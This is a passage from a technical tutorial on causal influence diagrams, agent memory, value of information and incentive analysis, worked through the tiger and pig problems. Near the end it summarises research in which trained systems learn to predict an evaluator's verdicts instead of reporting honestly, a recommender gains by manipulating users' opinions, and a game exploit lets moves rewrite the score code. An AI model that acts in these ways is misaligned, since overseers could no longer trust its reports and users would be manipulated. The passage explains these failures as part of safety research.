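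| Memory | Contents at step t | Contexts at D₁, D₂, D₃ | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | All actions and sounds so far | 1, 6, 36 | 2.72 |
| Current observation only | The latest sound | 1, 2, 2 | −3 |
| Memory node with three values | Whatever the update stores | 1, 3, 3 | 2.72 |
| Belief node | Probability that the tiger is on the left | 1, 3, 5 | 2.72 |

### Why a belief node can replace the history

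Hansen shows why the belief state is a sufficient statistic by taking two different histories that lead to the same belief b and working backwards from the last decision.

At the last decision, only the immediate reward matters. Its expected value for action a is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), which is the same for both histories, so the same action is best after both.

At an earlier decision, the agent also has to consider what it will observe next and what it will believe then. The probability of the next observation, Pr(o | a, b), is the denominator in Bayes' rule, and the rule itself gives the next belief, written τ(b, a, o). Neither depends on any fact about the history except b. If the value of every later situation depends only on the belief, then so does the value of this one:

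Vₜ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Vₜ₊₁(τ(b, a, o)) ].

One can set the value after the last decision to zero and apply this equation once per step, working backward to the first decision. This method is called *backward induction*, or dynamic programming.

The graph alone does not establish any of this. Suppose the tiger diagram contains a belief node B₃ with a link to D₃. The path O₂ ← S₂ → S₃ → R₃ stays open when only B₃ and D₃ are known, so the graphical test for useful observations would keep a link from O₂ to D₃. That link adds no value because of the numbers in the table for B₃. If the table instead computed B₃ from the latest sound alone, the graph would be identical, but the link would raise the best total from −3 to 2.72.

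With a belief node, the compact two-slice form can also show the agent's memory, because each slice has only one information link, from Bₜ to Dₜ.

### Solving the tiger diagram under three sets of links

With **perfect recall**, backward induction gives the values below. Each is the expected total from that decision onward if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The "safer door" is the one the tiger is less likely to be behind.

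| Decision | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Listen | Open the safer door |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₃ | 0.97 or 0.03 | −1 | 6.68 |
| D₃ | 0.85 or 0.15 | −1 | −6.5 |
| D₃ | 0.5 | −1 | −45 |
| D₂ | 0.85 or 0.15 | 3.72 | −7.5 |
| D₂ | 0.5 | −2 | −46 |
| D₁ | 0.5 | 2.72 | −47 |

The 3.72 is the agent's expected total reward from its second listen onward. Each listen gives a reward of −1. With probability 0.745 the second sound agrees with the first, and opening the safer door then has an expected reward of 6.68. With probability 0.255 the sounds disagree, and the agent listens again. The total is −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 = 3.72. Including the first listen reduces it to 2.72.

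**Current observation only.** Without memory, the probability that the tiger is on the left after a left sound at D₃ depends on the rule the agent used at D₂. If it always listened, the probability is 0.85. If it listened after a left sound and opened the left door after a right one, the probability is 0.78, because some of the sounds at D₃ follow an opened door and carry no information. No rule at D₁ and D₂ raises the probability above 0.85, and opening a door has a higher expected reward than listening only above 0.9, so the agent should always listen at D₃. At D₂ its belief is again at most 0.85, and opening a door cannot improve later rewards, so it should listen there too. At D₁, opening a door has an expected reward of −45, so the agent should also listen there. The best total is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3.

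If the agent observes the state itself, through a link from each position Sₜ to Dₜ, it earns 10 at every step. The value from each decision onward is therefore 10 at D₃, 20 at D₂ and 30 at D₁.

The number of deterministic policies is 3 raised to the number of contexts, since each context allows three actions. The memoryless diagram has 5 contexts and 3⁵ = 243 policies. The diagram with links from the state has 6 contexts and 729 policies. Perfect recall gives 43 contexts and 3⁴³ policies, or about 3 × 10²⁰. It is enough to consider deterministic policies, because Liu and Ihler show that in any influence diagram some deterministic policy does as well as the best randomized one.

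Most of the policies under perfect recall differ only in the actions they specify for situations that never arise. For example, an agent that always listens first does not need a plan for what to do after opening a door first. Under a deterministic policy, the sounds determine the agent's actions, so the agent can reconstruct its past actions from the sounds it has heard. Dropping the links from earlier decisions therefore keeps the best total at 2.72, while leaving 1, 2 and 4 contexts for the three decisions and 2,187 policies overall.

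Links from earlier decisions can matter when the agent has forgotten what it observed. Suppose that D₃ keeps its links from D₁, D₂ and O₃ but loses the one from O₂. The agent can still use its choice at D₂ to record the first sound, by listening again if the sound came from the left and opening the left door if it came from the right. If it sees at D₃ that it listened at D₂, it knows that the first sound came from the left. The expected total is −1 + 0.5 × 3.72 + 0.5 × (−7.5) = −2.89, which is slightly better than −3, even though the agent opens a door half the time at an average loss of 6.5 so that its choice at D₂ reveals the first sound.

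### How much memory is enough

Suppose each decision depends only on a memory node, as in Wilson's description. If the node has only one possible value, it stores nothing, and the best total is −3. With two values, the agent can record at step 2 which side the sound came from, and at step 3 whether both sounds came from the left. It then opens the right-hand door if both did and listens otherwise, for a total of −0.14. With three values, it can distinguish two left sounds, two right sounds and one from each side, which is enough to reach a total of 2.72.

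Longer problems may require the agent to remember more. In the infinite version, the best policy waits until one side leads by two sounds, so a counter with five values, from −2 to 2, is enough. With the less reliable hearing, the best policy waits for a lead of five, so the counter needs eleven values.

In Lauritzen and Nilsson's pig problem, memory hardly matters. A pig sells for 1,000 kroner after four months if healthy and 300 if diseased. At each of three monthly visits a vet tests it and can inject a drug for 100 kroner. The test detects the disease with probability 0.8 and gives a healthy pig a clean result with probability 0.9. The pig starts out diseased with probability 0.1. The probabilities of being diseased a month later are as follows:

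| Pig this month | Without an injection | With an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Diseased | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A breeder who remembers every test and injection can expect 729 kroner. That breeder never treats in the first month, treats in the second only if both tests so far were positive, and treats in the third if the latest test or both earlier ones were positive. A breeder who knows only the latest result can expect 727 kroner, and also never treats in the first month but then treats whenever the latest test is positive.

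Memory is worth 5.72 in the tiger problem but only 2 kroner out of 729 in the pig problem, because a single test is usually enough to decide whether to inject a pig, while a single sound is not enough to justify opening a door. In the third month, an injection raises a diseased pig's expected price by 0.4 × 700 = 280 kroner and a healthy pig's by 70, so it is worth its cost once the probability of disease exceeds 1/7, or about 0.14. For a pig with no injections so far, that probability is 0.84 after a positive test and 0.12 after a negative one. In the tiger problem, the threshold for opening a door is 0.9, and a single sound gets the agent only to 0.85.

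### A memoryless diagram with a belief-based planner

One can easily draw a diagram without memory and then solve it as if the agent had memory, as in Ceriscioli and Mohan's 2026 paper on planning under distribution shifts. They define the policy for a decision node as a function of its parents' values, and the policy of a causal POMDP as a function from the values of the observable variables to actions. Together, these definitions give each decision information links from only the current observables. But a few lines later, the agent updates a belief after every observation, and the equation for a policy's value applies the policy to that belief.

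The two versions are compatible for evaluating a given policy. Ceriscioli and Mohan count the observables as part of the state, so after each observation the belief assigns probability 1 to what the agent has just observed. A policy that uses only the current observation from the belief is still memoryless, and the equation gives its correct value.

The difference appears when the agent looks for the best policy. In their planning results, the agent picks the best action separately for each belief. In the tiger problem, the sounds "left, left" and "right, left" both end with a left sound, but they give beliefs of 0.97 and 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. The planner opens the right door in the first case and listens in the second. A function of the current sound must give the same action in both cases, so the diagram cannot achieve the planner's total of 2.72, and its best total is −3.

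Their theorem that the value function is piecewise linear and convex still holds, because its proof uses beliefs rather than a policy defined on observables. Only the diagram needs repair, either by adding the missing links from earlier observations and decisions or by linking a belief node to each decision. If the agent also has to infer which shift has occurred, this node must hold a joint belief about the state and the shift, which their update rule computes. The belief could also become another observable state variable. The policy would then be a function of observables, as in the definition, but this variable could take infinitely many values over an infinite horizon, so the set of states would no longer be finite.

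### What solving costs

With perfect recall, the number of contexts in the tiger problem multiplies by six at every step, so the tenth decision has 6⁹ = 10,077,696 contexts. The number of distinct beliefs at decision t is only 2t − 1, or 19 at the tenth, because the belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other since a door last opened. In most problems, different histories usually lead to different beliefs, and a belief over many states is a long list of numbers. Boutilier and Poole note in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* that dynamic programming on beliefs avoids handling the history explicitly but requires a lot of computation.

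The difficulty comes partly from the problem itself. Finding the best policy for a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable this way, includes NP.

Algorithms for influence diagrams usually work with histories. They first sum over the variables that the agent never observes, which leaves a table with an entry for every combination of history and last action, or 36 × 3 = 108 entries for the tiger problem. Hansen reports that the best such algorithms can handle only a few decisions, while POMDP algorithms, which use beliefs, handle many steps much better. His own algorithm can use histories, beliefs or a mixture of the two, depending on the problem. This matters for problems that do not fit the POMDP form, such as those with delayed observations.

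Keeping the rewards in separate nodes also reduces computation. *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (Tatman and Shachter, 1990) introduced the *super value node*, which combines the values of other utility nodes, for example by adding them. The graph then shows that the total is a sum, and dynamic programming can optimise each decision using only the rewards it can still affect. In the tiger problem, three separate reward tables have 6 entries each. A single table for the total would need 216 entries, one for every combination of positions and actions over the three steps.

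Forgetful agents have fewer policies and are in some ways easier to plan for. The largest table that Lauritzen and Nilsson's method needs for the forgetful breeder stays the same size as months are added, while the one for the breeder with full records keeps growing. But removing links can make a problem harder, because it can prevent the planner from solving the last decision first. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* cites a proof that limited-memory diagrams are NP-hard to solve even when at most one path joins any two nodes, no variable has more than three values, and the decisions have no information links.

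The same paper gives an approximation method that guarantees a value as close to the best as the user chooses, with a running time that grows polynomially with the size of the diagram and the precision required. The guarantee holds only if there is a limit on the number of values per variable and on the *treewidth*, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. The memoryless tiger diagram meets both conditions for any horizon. With perfect recall, it fails the treewidth condition, because the treewidth is at least the number of parents of the last decision, which grows with the horizon and reaches 38 with 20 decisions.

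### Improving one decision at a time

A common way to solve limited-memory diagrams is Lauritzen and Nilsson's *single policy updating*. It starts with some policy for every decision, then goes through the decisions one at a time, finding the best policy for each while holding the others fixed. Expected utility never falls, and the procedure stops when a full round brings no improvement.

For the forgetful pig breeder, Lauritzen and Nilsson start with a policy of treating at random, which has an expected value of 644 kroner. Updating the third month's decision raises this to 667, then updating the second month's raises it to 690 and the first month's to 727. A second round of updates changes nothing. There are 64 deterministic policies, so they could check every one, and none does better than 727.

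The procedure is only guaranteed to find a *local optimum*, where no change to a single decision helps but changing two together might. Liu and Ihler give a minimal example with two decisions, each 0 or 1. The utility is 1 if both are 1, 0.5 if both are 0, and 0 if they differ. If neither decision can depend on the other, the procedure can stop with both at 0, because switching only one to 1 lowers the utility from 0.5 to 0. With a link from the first decision to the second, the best rule for the second is to copy the first, whatever the first is, so the best choice for the first is 1. The link makes the best policy easier to find but doesn't raise its utility, which is 1 either way.

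The tiger problem has a similar trap if the agent must learn to use its memory. Let the agent choose what to write in a one-bit note after the first sound, and let D₃ have links from the note and the second sound. Suppose the agent always writes the same thing and listens at every decision. Changing only what it writes does not help, since the agent ignores the note at D₃, and changing only the policy at D₃ does not help because the note holds no information about the first sound. The total stays at −3, while writing down the first sound and using it at D₃ would give 2.72. As long as the agent ignores the note at D₃, every writing rule is equally good, so the procedure can escape only if it happens to pick an informative one.

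No such trap exists if the best rule for each decision does not depend on the rules used at earlier decisions. One can then solve the decisions from last to first. Van Merwijk and colleagues call diagrams with this property *soluble*, and others say they have *sufficient recall*. Every diagram with perfect recall has this property. To test for it, one adds to each decision a parent node that represents the choice of rule for that decision. The diagram passes if the decisions can be ordered so that, for each decision, the rule nodes of earlier decisions are d-separated from the utilities it can affect, given the decision and its parents.

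The memoryless tiger diagram fails because the rule at D₂ affects S₃ through D₂, and the agent at D₃ does not know which action it took at D₂. Solving the diagram backwards still worked above, but only because, with the given numbers, listening at D₃ was best for every earlier rule.

### Memory as a costly choice

In all these diagrams the modeller decides how much the agent remembers. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, let the agent decide and charge it for the memory it uses. They want to model people and firms with limited cognitive resources. One example is a company that pays for cloud storage.

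A structural causal decision process (SCDP) starts from a diagram of one period, with state, decision and utility variables. Equations determine the state and utility variables, and constraints limit the agent's choices. Each decision has its own information links, and one variable serves as the discount factor. A mapping carries values from the end of one period to the start of the next, but only those the modeller includes.

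The information that must pass from one period to the next depends on the rewards as well as the environment. Benthall and Lujan show this with a consumer who lives for two periods. If enjoyment in the second period depends only on what the consumer spends then, the consumer only needs to know how much money is available. If the consumer also has habits, so that high spending in the first period makes the same spending less enjoyable in the second, the best choice may depend on both the money available and the earlier spending.

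Their example of costly memory is a consumer whose income has a lasting part and a temporary part, but who sees only the total money available. Past totals would help to separate the two parts, so the consumer makes three decisions each period: how to update the estimate of the lasting part, how much to spend, and how precisely to store the estimate. Storage adds random noise to the estimate in proportion to a number r that the consumer chooses. The cost of storage is 1/r, so a more precise memory costs more.

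The tiger problem allows a similar choice. Suppose the agent forgets the first sound by its third decision unless it buys a note of it, and the note is correct with probability q. If q is above about 0.66, the best total before paying for the note is 16.94q − 14.22. Below that threshold the note is useless, because the belief stays below 0.9 even when the note agrees with the second sound. If a perfect note costs 3 and a 90% reliable one costs 1, the totals after payment are −0.28 and 0.03, so the agent should buy the 90% reliable note.

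Benthall and Lujan claim that SCDPs are strictly more expressive than POMDPs, and that no POMDP can model their costly-memory example. They base this on how people usually solve POMDPs, using a belief that summarises all past observations, and do not offer a formal proof.

Putting the memory into the POMDP itself reproduces the environment but not the agent's problem. The note becomes part of the state, buying it becomes an action, and its price is subtracted from the reward. But an ordinary POMDP policy can depend on the whole history, so the agent remembers the first sound without buying the note. It therefore never buys one and earns 2.72. The right answer requires restricting the agent to policies that use only the note and the current sound, and that restriction is not part of the POMDP.

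A less obvious translation does work, at least when all the variables have finitely many values. In this translation, the POMDP's decision-maker is a planner who writes instructions for the forgetful agent. The hidden state consists of the tiger's position, the latest sound and the contents of the note. Each of the planner's actions is a rule that specifies what the agent should do and write for every combination of note and sound. The planner observes nothing, so its perfect memory contains only the rules it has already chosen. Its best sequence of rules has the same value as the forgetful agent's best policy, and the penalty for notes can go into the reward as before.

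The claim therefore holds only if a POMDP must describe the forgetful agent directly, with one action for each thing the agent does. The translation is much harder to read and solve. With a one-bit note, two sounds, three actions and two possible notes to write next, a single step has 6⁴ = 1,296 possible rules. In the consumer example the variables are continuous, so the planner would have to choose among infinitely many rules.

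Benthall and Lujan also count support for changing discount factors as an advantage of SCDPs. A POMDP can simulate such factors with a state variable that records whether the process is still running, as long as none of them exceeds 1.

Limited-memory influence diagrams could already represent a finite version of the costly-memory problem by treating writing the note as a decision and its price as a utility. SCDPs add a standard way to repeat such a diagram over time and to build it from smaller models. Solving it remains difficult, and Benthall and Lujan do not promise that every model built this way can be solved efficiently.

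## Which observations are worth having

In the tiger problem, memory is worth 5.72 to the agent. Seeing the tiger before every decision is worth 27.28, because it raises the best total from 2.72 to 30. Calculating each value requires solving the problem twice, but the graph alone is often enough to determine whether an observation could ever help.

Both are *values of information*. The value of a variable X for a decision D is how much adding the link X → D raises the best achievable expected total. X must not be downstream of D, because the link would then create a loop. For a single decision-maker, the value is never negative, since the agent can ignore what it sees. This does not hold for games. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note in *What You Earn from What You Learn* that better recall can hurt when there are two players.

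The value of a link depends on which other links are present. An agent that sees the tiger before just one of its three decisions can open the right door once and listen twice, for a total of 8, which is 5.28 more than it can expect without that link. Seeing the tiger before a second decision adds 11, and before the third another 11. The first link adds less because the agent could already partly infer the tiger's location from the sounds.

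### A test for one decision

Suppose the diagram has only one decision, D. A link from X can be valuable only if X is d-connected to a utility node downstream of D, given D and its other parents. In other words, the decision must be able to affect the utility, and X must carry information about that utility that the other observations lack. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues turn the test into a walk through the graph:

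1. Check that X is not downstream of D.
2. Mark D and all its parents except X.
3. Follow the arrows from D to a utility node, and start the walk there.
4. Walk against the arrows, without passing through a marked node. At any unmarked node, it is allowed to turn and walk with the arrows.
5. When walking with the arrows, continue through unmarked nodes. At a marked node, turn and walk against the arrows again.

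If no such walk reaches X, the link is *nonrequisite*, and some optimal policy ignores X whatever the probabilities and rewards are.

Letting a walk turn at marked nodes covers observations that help only in combination with others. Suppose a coin toss has decided whether the agent's left and right microphones are swapped. The coin is independent of the tiger's position, but a walk can go from the reward back to the tiger's position, forward to a sound the agent has heard, and back to the coin. If the agent doesn't know whether the microphones are swapped, it can't learn the tiger's side from the sounds, and its best total is −3. Seeing the coin brings the total back to 2.72.

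Everitt and colleagues prove in *Agent Incentives* that the test is also *complete*, meaning that if a walk reaches X, some choice of probabilities and rewards makes the link valuable. The proof has to construct a suitable problem because d-connection alone is not enough. X and the utility can be dependent even when observing X does not change the best achievable expected utility. In the simplest case, X is a copy of a fair coin, and the agent receives 1 if its decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The best achievable expected utility is then 1 with the link and 0.5 without it.

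### Why the current state makes memory useless

We can apply the test to the last decision in the tiger problem, D₃, by fixing the rules for D₁ and D₂, which makes them chance nodes. The only utility downstream of D₃ is R₃, whose parents are S₃ and D₃.

If the agent sees the tiger, S₃ has a link to D₃. Both parents of R₃ are then marked, which blocks the walk at its first step. If the agent only hears sounds, S₃ is unmarked, and the walk can go through it to earlier time steps.

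| Candidate link to D₃ | Agent sees the tiger | Agent only hears sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Current sound O₃ | Blocked at S₃ | Open: R₃ ← S₃ → O₃ |
| Earlier sound O₂ | Blocked at S₃ | Open: R₃ ← S₃ ← S₂ → O₂ |
| Previous action D₂ | Blocked at S₃ | Open: R₃ ← S₃ ← D₂ |
| First action D₁ | Blocked at S₃ | Open: R₃ ← S₃ ← S₂ ← D₁ |

In a longer diagram, the walk can continue through the hidden positions back to the first step. The graph of a partially observed problem therefore doesn't show when the past can be safely forgotten. In the tiger problem, the probabilities show that everything before the last door opening can be forgotten, because it doesn't affect where the tiger is now.

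With several decisions, the order in which links are tested matters. Suppose the agent sees the tiger at every step and remembers all its past positions. When the link from S₁ to D₂ is tested, there is a path from R₃ back through D₃ to S₁, because D₃ also has a link from S₁. The useless link to D₂ passes the test only because of the equally useless link to D₃. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, avoid this by removing nonrequisite links from the last decision first and working backwards. For the fully observed tiger problem, this leaves one link per decision, from the current position.

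Removing these links does not change the best expected utility, and the diagram then takes less computation to solve. In an example with four decisions, Nilsson and Lauritzen's method reduces the largest group of variables that the calculation must handle together from six to four. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) adds that a node can also be removed if it loses its last outgoing arrow this way, as both sound nodes do when the agent can see the tiger.

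### Several decisions and solubility

Removing nonrequisite links is safe in any diagram. Whether all the remaining links could be valuable is harder to establish, and the known answer covers only soluble diagrams, those in which one can solve the decisions from last to first. If Πⱼ is the rule node of decision Dⱼ, the condition for solubility is that, for some order of the decisions and every i,

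{Π₁, …, Πᵢ₋₁} ⊥ U(Dᵢ) | {Dᵢ} ∪ Pa(Dᵢ).

Here U(Dᵢ) is the set of utilities downstream of Dᵢ, Pa(Dᵢ) is the set of its parents, and ⊥ means d-separation.

Perfect recall guarantees this. The only arrow from Πⱼ goes into Dⱼ, so every path from Πⱼ passes through Dⱼ. A later decision with perfect recall has links from Dⱼ and from all of Dⱼ's parents. If the path leaves Dⱼ along an outgoing arrow, it is blocked at Dⱼ, which is known. If it goes from Dⱼ to another parent of Dⱼ, it is blocked at that parent, which is also known.

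If the agent remembers at D₃ what it did at D₂ but forgets the sound O₂ it heard beforehand, the path Π₂ → D₂ ← O₂ ← S₂ → S₃ → R₃ reopens. What the agent can infer about the tiger from its action at D₂ then depends on the rule that produced the action, so D₃ cannot be solved before D₂. However, a diagram can be soluble without perfect recall. In the fully observed problem, a link from the current state to each decision is enough.

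Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that in a soluble diagram, a link from a chance node X to a decision D has positive value for some choice of probabilities and rewards if and only if it remains after all nonrequisite links are removed. The main difficulty in the proof is that a later decision may make an observation at an earlier one unnecessary. For example, if the agent is rewarded for matching a coin that it sees at both decisions, it can match the coin at the second decision without having seen it at the first.

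The solution is to give the later decision a second task. For example, two sealed envelopes, numbered 0 and 1, each contain a random bit. At the first decision, the agent chooses one to open. At the second, it sees the coin and the contents of the open envelope, then names an envelope and states which bit is in it. It earns one point if the bit is correct and another if the envelope's number matches the coin. An agent that sees the coin at the first decision opens the matching envelope and always earns 2. An agent that doesn't see it then opens the wrong envelope half the time. In that case, its best option is to name the other envelope and guess the bit, which earns 1.5 on average. Its expected total is 1.75, so seeing the coin at the first decision is worth 0.25. The full proof chains such tasks together when there are more decisions.

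The theorem applies only to links from chance nodes. Links from the agent's own past decisions can pass the test and still be worthless for every choice of probabilities and utilities. In the tiger diagram, D₁ has no parents, so an optimal policy can fix it in advance, and later decisions gain nothing from observing it. With perfect recall, the link from D₂ to D₃ is also worthless, because the agent can work out what it did at D₂ from what it knew then.

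### What the links are worth in the tiger problem

All six information links in the perfect-recall tiger diagram pass the test. Removing them one at a time, with the others left in place, gives their values:

| Link | Best total without it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ → D₂ | 2.72 | 0 |
| O₂ → D₂ | 2.72 | 0 |
| D₁ → D₃ | 2.72 | 0 |
| D₂ → D₃ | 2.72 | 0 |
| O₂ → D₃ | −2.89 | 5.61 |
| O₃ → D₃ | −3 | 5.72 |

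The first sound is worth nothing at D₂ because the agent listens again whichever side the sound came from. It matters only at D₃, where the agent compares the two sounds. Remembering it there is worth 5.61, slightly less than the 5.72 for memory as a whole, because an agent that forgets the first sound but remembers its second action can use that action as a rough record of the sound.

Past rewards also pass the test. Let C₁ be a chance node that copies the first reward, with parents S₁ and D₁ and a link to D₂. The walk R₂ ← S₂ ← S₁ → C₁ is open, but the link from C₁ to D₂ has no value. The reward gives information about the tiger's position only when the agent opens a door, and the tiger then moves at random.

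The value of seeing past rewards depends on that move and on the horizon. Suppose the tiger stays where it is after a door opens. With three decisions, seeing rewards is still worth nothing. The agent could listen once, open the more promising door at an average loss of 6.5, learn from the reward where the tiger is, and then collect 10. This plan totals 2.5, less than the 2.72 the agent can get without seeing rewards. With four decisions, the same plan collects 10 twice and totals 12.5. The best total without seeing rewards is 7.44, so seeing them is now worth 5.06.

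These calculations are reliable only if both optima are correct. According to *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026), one of two existing solvers assumes perfect recall, and the other is not guaranteed to find the best policy in some limited-memory diagrams. A solver that stops at a policy worth −3 in a diagram where the agent could use a note would value the note at zero.

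Even if the rewards are unknown, one can ask how valuable information could be. Berker and colleagues fix the probabilities and look for the largest ratio, over all nonnegative payoffs, of the best expected payoff with the information to the best without it. For each policy of the better-informed agent, they draw a graph of the outcomes it can reach, connecting two outcomes if no single policy of the less informed agent could reach both. When an agent with perfect recall gains full information, the largest ratio equals the size of the largest set of mutually connected outcomes in any of these graphs.

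For the tiger problem with three decisions, this number is 8. A ratio of 8 occurs if the agent receives 1 for finding the prize three times in a row and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the tiger always succeeds, while one that cannot see it succeeds with probability 1/8, because opening doors produces no useful sounds. The measure does not work with the problem's actual rewards because some are negative, and adding a constant to all of them would change the ratio.

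Computing the ratio is hard in general. Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is NP-complete for full information and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for restoring memory, which is harder under standard assumptions. By contrast, testing a link on the graph takes time proportional to the graph's size.

### When the agent forgets

Nobody has proved a complete test for diagrams that are not soluble. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, start with a small case that existing tests could not settle. An agent sees how a coin landed at its first decision. At its second, it knows only its first choice, and it gets a utility of 1 if its second choice matches the coin. It can copy the coin at the first decision and repeat that choice at the second, for an expected utility of 1. Without the link between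 the decisions, its expected utility would be only 0.5. Remembering its first choice is therefore worth 0.5, although it would be worth nothing if the agent also remembered the coin.

Their main theorem gives three conditions under which any link in a diagram can be valuable for some choice of numbers:

- Every decision can affect the outcome.
- Every observation is d-connected to the outcome, given the decision that uses it and that decision's other observations.
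- For every link, the connection stays open even given the other decisions and what the agent observes at them, together with any decisions that follow from these.

Once the pointless links from D₁ are removed, the tiger diagram in which the agent forgets the first sound but remembers its second action meets all three conditions. The link from D₂ to D₃ can therefore be valuable. With the numbers from the tiger problem, it is worth 0.11, the difference between −2.89 and −3.

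When the third condition fails, a link may or may not be worthless. An earlier test by Lee and Bareinboim identifies some worthless links that the simpler tests miss, but it has several requirements, and Carey and colleagues show the necessity of only one. Going further is hard because other decisions can pass information along in unexpected ways. In one of their examples, the best expected utility is 10.99 with a link and 10.95 without it. After they add two more decisions to the graph, the agent can use these to relay the missing observation, and the best expected utility becomes 11 with or without the link. Proving that a link can matter requires constructing a problem in which no such relay works, and for some graphs they do not know how to do so.

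### Hidden from the agent or hidden from its developers

An information link records what the agent observes, but the developers who train an AI system also see only part of its environment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) uses CIDs to distinguish what the agent observes from what the developers observe. A variable is *latent* for the agent at a decision if it has no information link to that decision. It is latent for the developers if they do not observe it, in which case their training feedback cannot depend on it directly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things that are latent for the developers. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model and observations, even if it is false.

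In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a system labels computer code as correct or incorrect and receives a reward of 1 when its label matches a human engineer's verdict. Suppose the engineer is always right on the training examples but would miss subtle bugs elsewhere. Reporting whether the code is correct and predicting the engineer's verdict then earn the same reward throughout training. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the system that predicts the verdict if the feedback follows the evaluator's best guess, the evaluator makes mistakes under some other distribution but not in training, and the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under all distributions is dishonest. This second result assumes a single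 decision that affects nothing in the environment except the utility, and an optimal policy that depends on the environment's probabilities.

The "impossibility" in the title means that a guarantee is impossible. The theorem doesn't give a probability that training will go wrong, and it doesn't cover methods that favour honest agents based on something other than their behaviour in training, such as their internal workings. It also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Otherwise, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be, because the question could refer to something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

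## What the agent gains by influencing

The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when it could gain utility through its decision's effect on that variable. A decision can also affect variables that the agent has no reason to affect. In the tiger problem, for example, opening a door moves the tiger, but the agent opens the door to get the prize.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues describe an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks. An emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the algorithm may gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. If the algorithm instead earns utility from clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions.

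The opinions may still change as a side effect, because the posts that people like to click on may also be persuasive. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls this an *impact incentive*. A variable has one if every optimal policy moves it away from where some baseline policy would leave it, whether or not the agent gains from the change. One remedy is to penalise the agent for such changes. The penalty gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the opinions, because it now gains by keeping them near the baseline.

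### The definition and its test

The definition compares what happens in a run with what would have happened in the same run if one variable had responded to a different decision. Probability tables do not contain enough information for this comparison, so each chance and utility variable has to be a function of its parents and a random noise term. "The same run" means that all the noise terms keep their values. In the tiger problem, the sound after listening comes from the tiger's side unless its noise term, with probability 0.15, switches it to the other side.

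Let X_d be the value that X would have had if the agent had chosen d. Let U(X_d) be the total utility when X takes that value but the agent's decision stays as it was. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent has observed (pa_D), if for every optimal policy π* some alternative decision d gives

E[U(X_d) | pa_D, π*] ≠ E[U | pa_D, π*].

At the first decision in the tiger problem, with the best policy fixed for the other two, the agent listens and expects a total reward of 2.72. If we replace only the sound O₂ with the one that would have followed opening a door, which is random, the two sounds agree half the time. When they agree, the agent opens a door that is right with probability 0.85, for an average reward of −6.5. The expected total falls to −2 + 0.5 × (−6.5) + 0.5 × (−1) = −5.75, so the agent has an incentive to influence the first sound.

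Replacing only the tiger's position S₂, by contrast, leaves the total at 2.72. After a door is opened, the tiger would be equally likely to be on either side, as before, and both sounds would depend on its new position. At its first decision, the agent therefore has no incentive to influence where the tiger goes.

The graphical test is simpler than the definition. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node:

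D → … → X → … → U.

If no directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so no choice of probabilities and utilities creates an incentive to influence X. When there is such a path, some choice does. For example, let the decision be 0 or 1, let every variable on the path copy the one before it, and let the utility equal the last copy. The agent chooses 1 and earns 1, but it would earn 0 if X were held at 0, the value X takes when the decision is 0.

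### Value of control and response incentives

Two related concepts ask different questions about a variable.

| Concept | Question | Small diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent gain by affecting X through its decision? | D → X → U |
| Value of control | Would the agent gain if it could also choose the mechanism that produces X? | X → U ← D |
| Response incentive | Would a change imposed on X change the decision under every optimal policy? | X → D → U and X → U |

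The tests for value of control and for response incentives both start by removing the nonrequisite information links. The diagram then allows value of control for a variable X if a directed path remains from X to a utility node, and a response incentive on X if a directed path remains from X to the decision.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The lecturer has some information about how many graduate students are in the class, but cannot know in advance who will be ill. Both affect attendance. The lecturer has also seen the reviews of a recent paper, which have nothing to do with the class. The tests give these results:

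| Variable | Instrumental control incentive | Value of control | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Possible | Possible | No |
| Student illness | No | Possible | No |
| Number of graduate students | No | Possible | Possible |
| Reviews of the lecturer's paper | No | No | No |

Value of control overstates what an agent will try to do. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess player would gain from the opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring it about. But value of control can still be a useful warning when the diagram may be missing an arrow. In *Understanding Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. A diagram of the game as its designers intended would have no path from the player's moves to the code that computes the score, but the score code would still have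 value of control.

A response incentive also differs from value of information. Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education. The prediction then responds to race through the school, although learning the applicant's race would not improve it. If the university stops using the school to make predictions, the response incentive disappears, but race becomes worth knowing.

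### More than one decision

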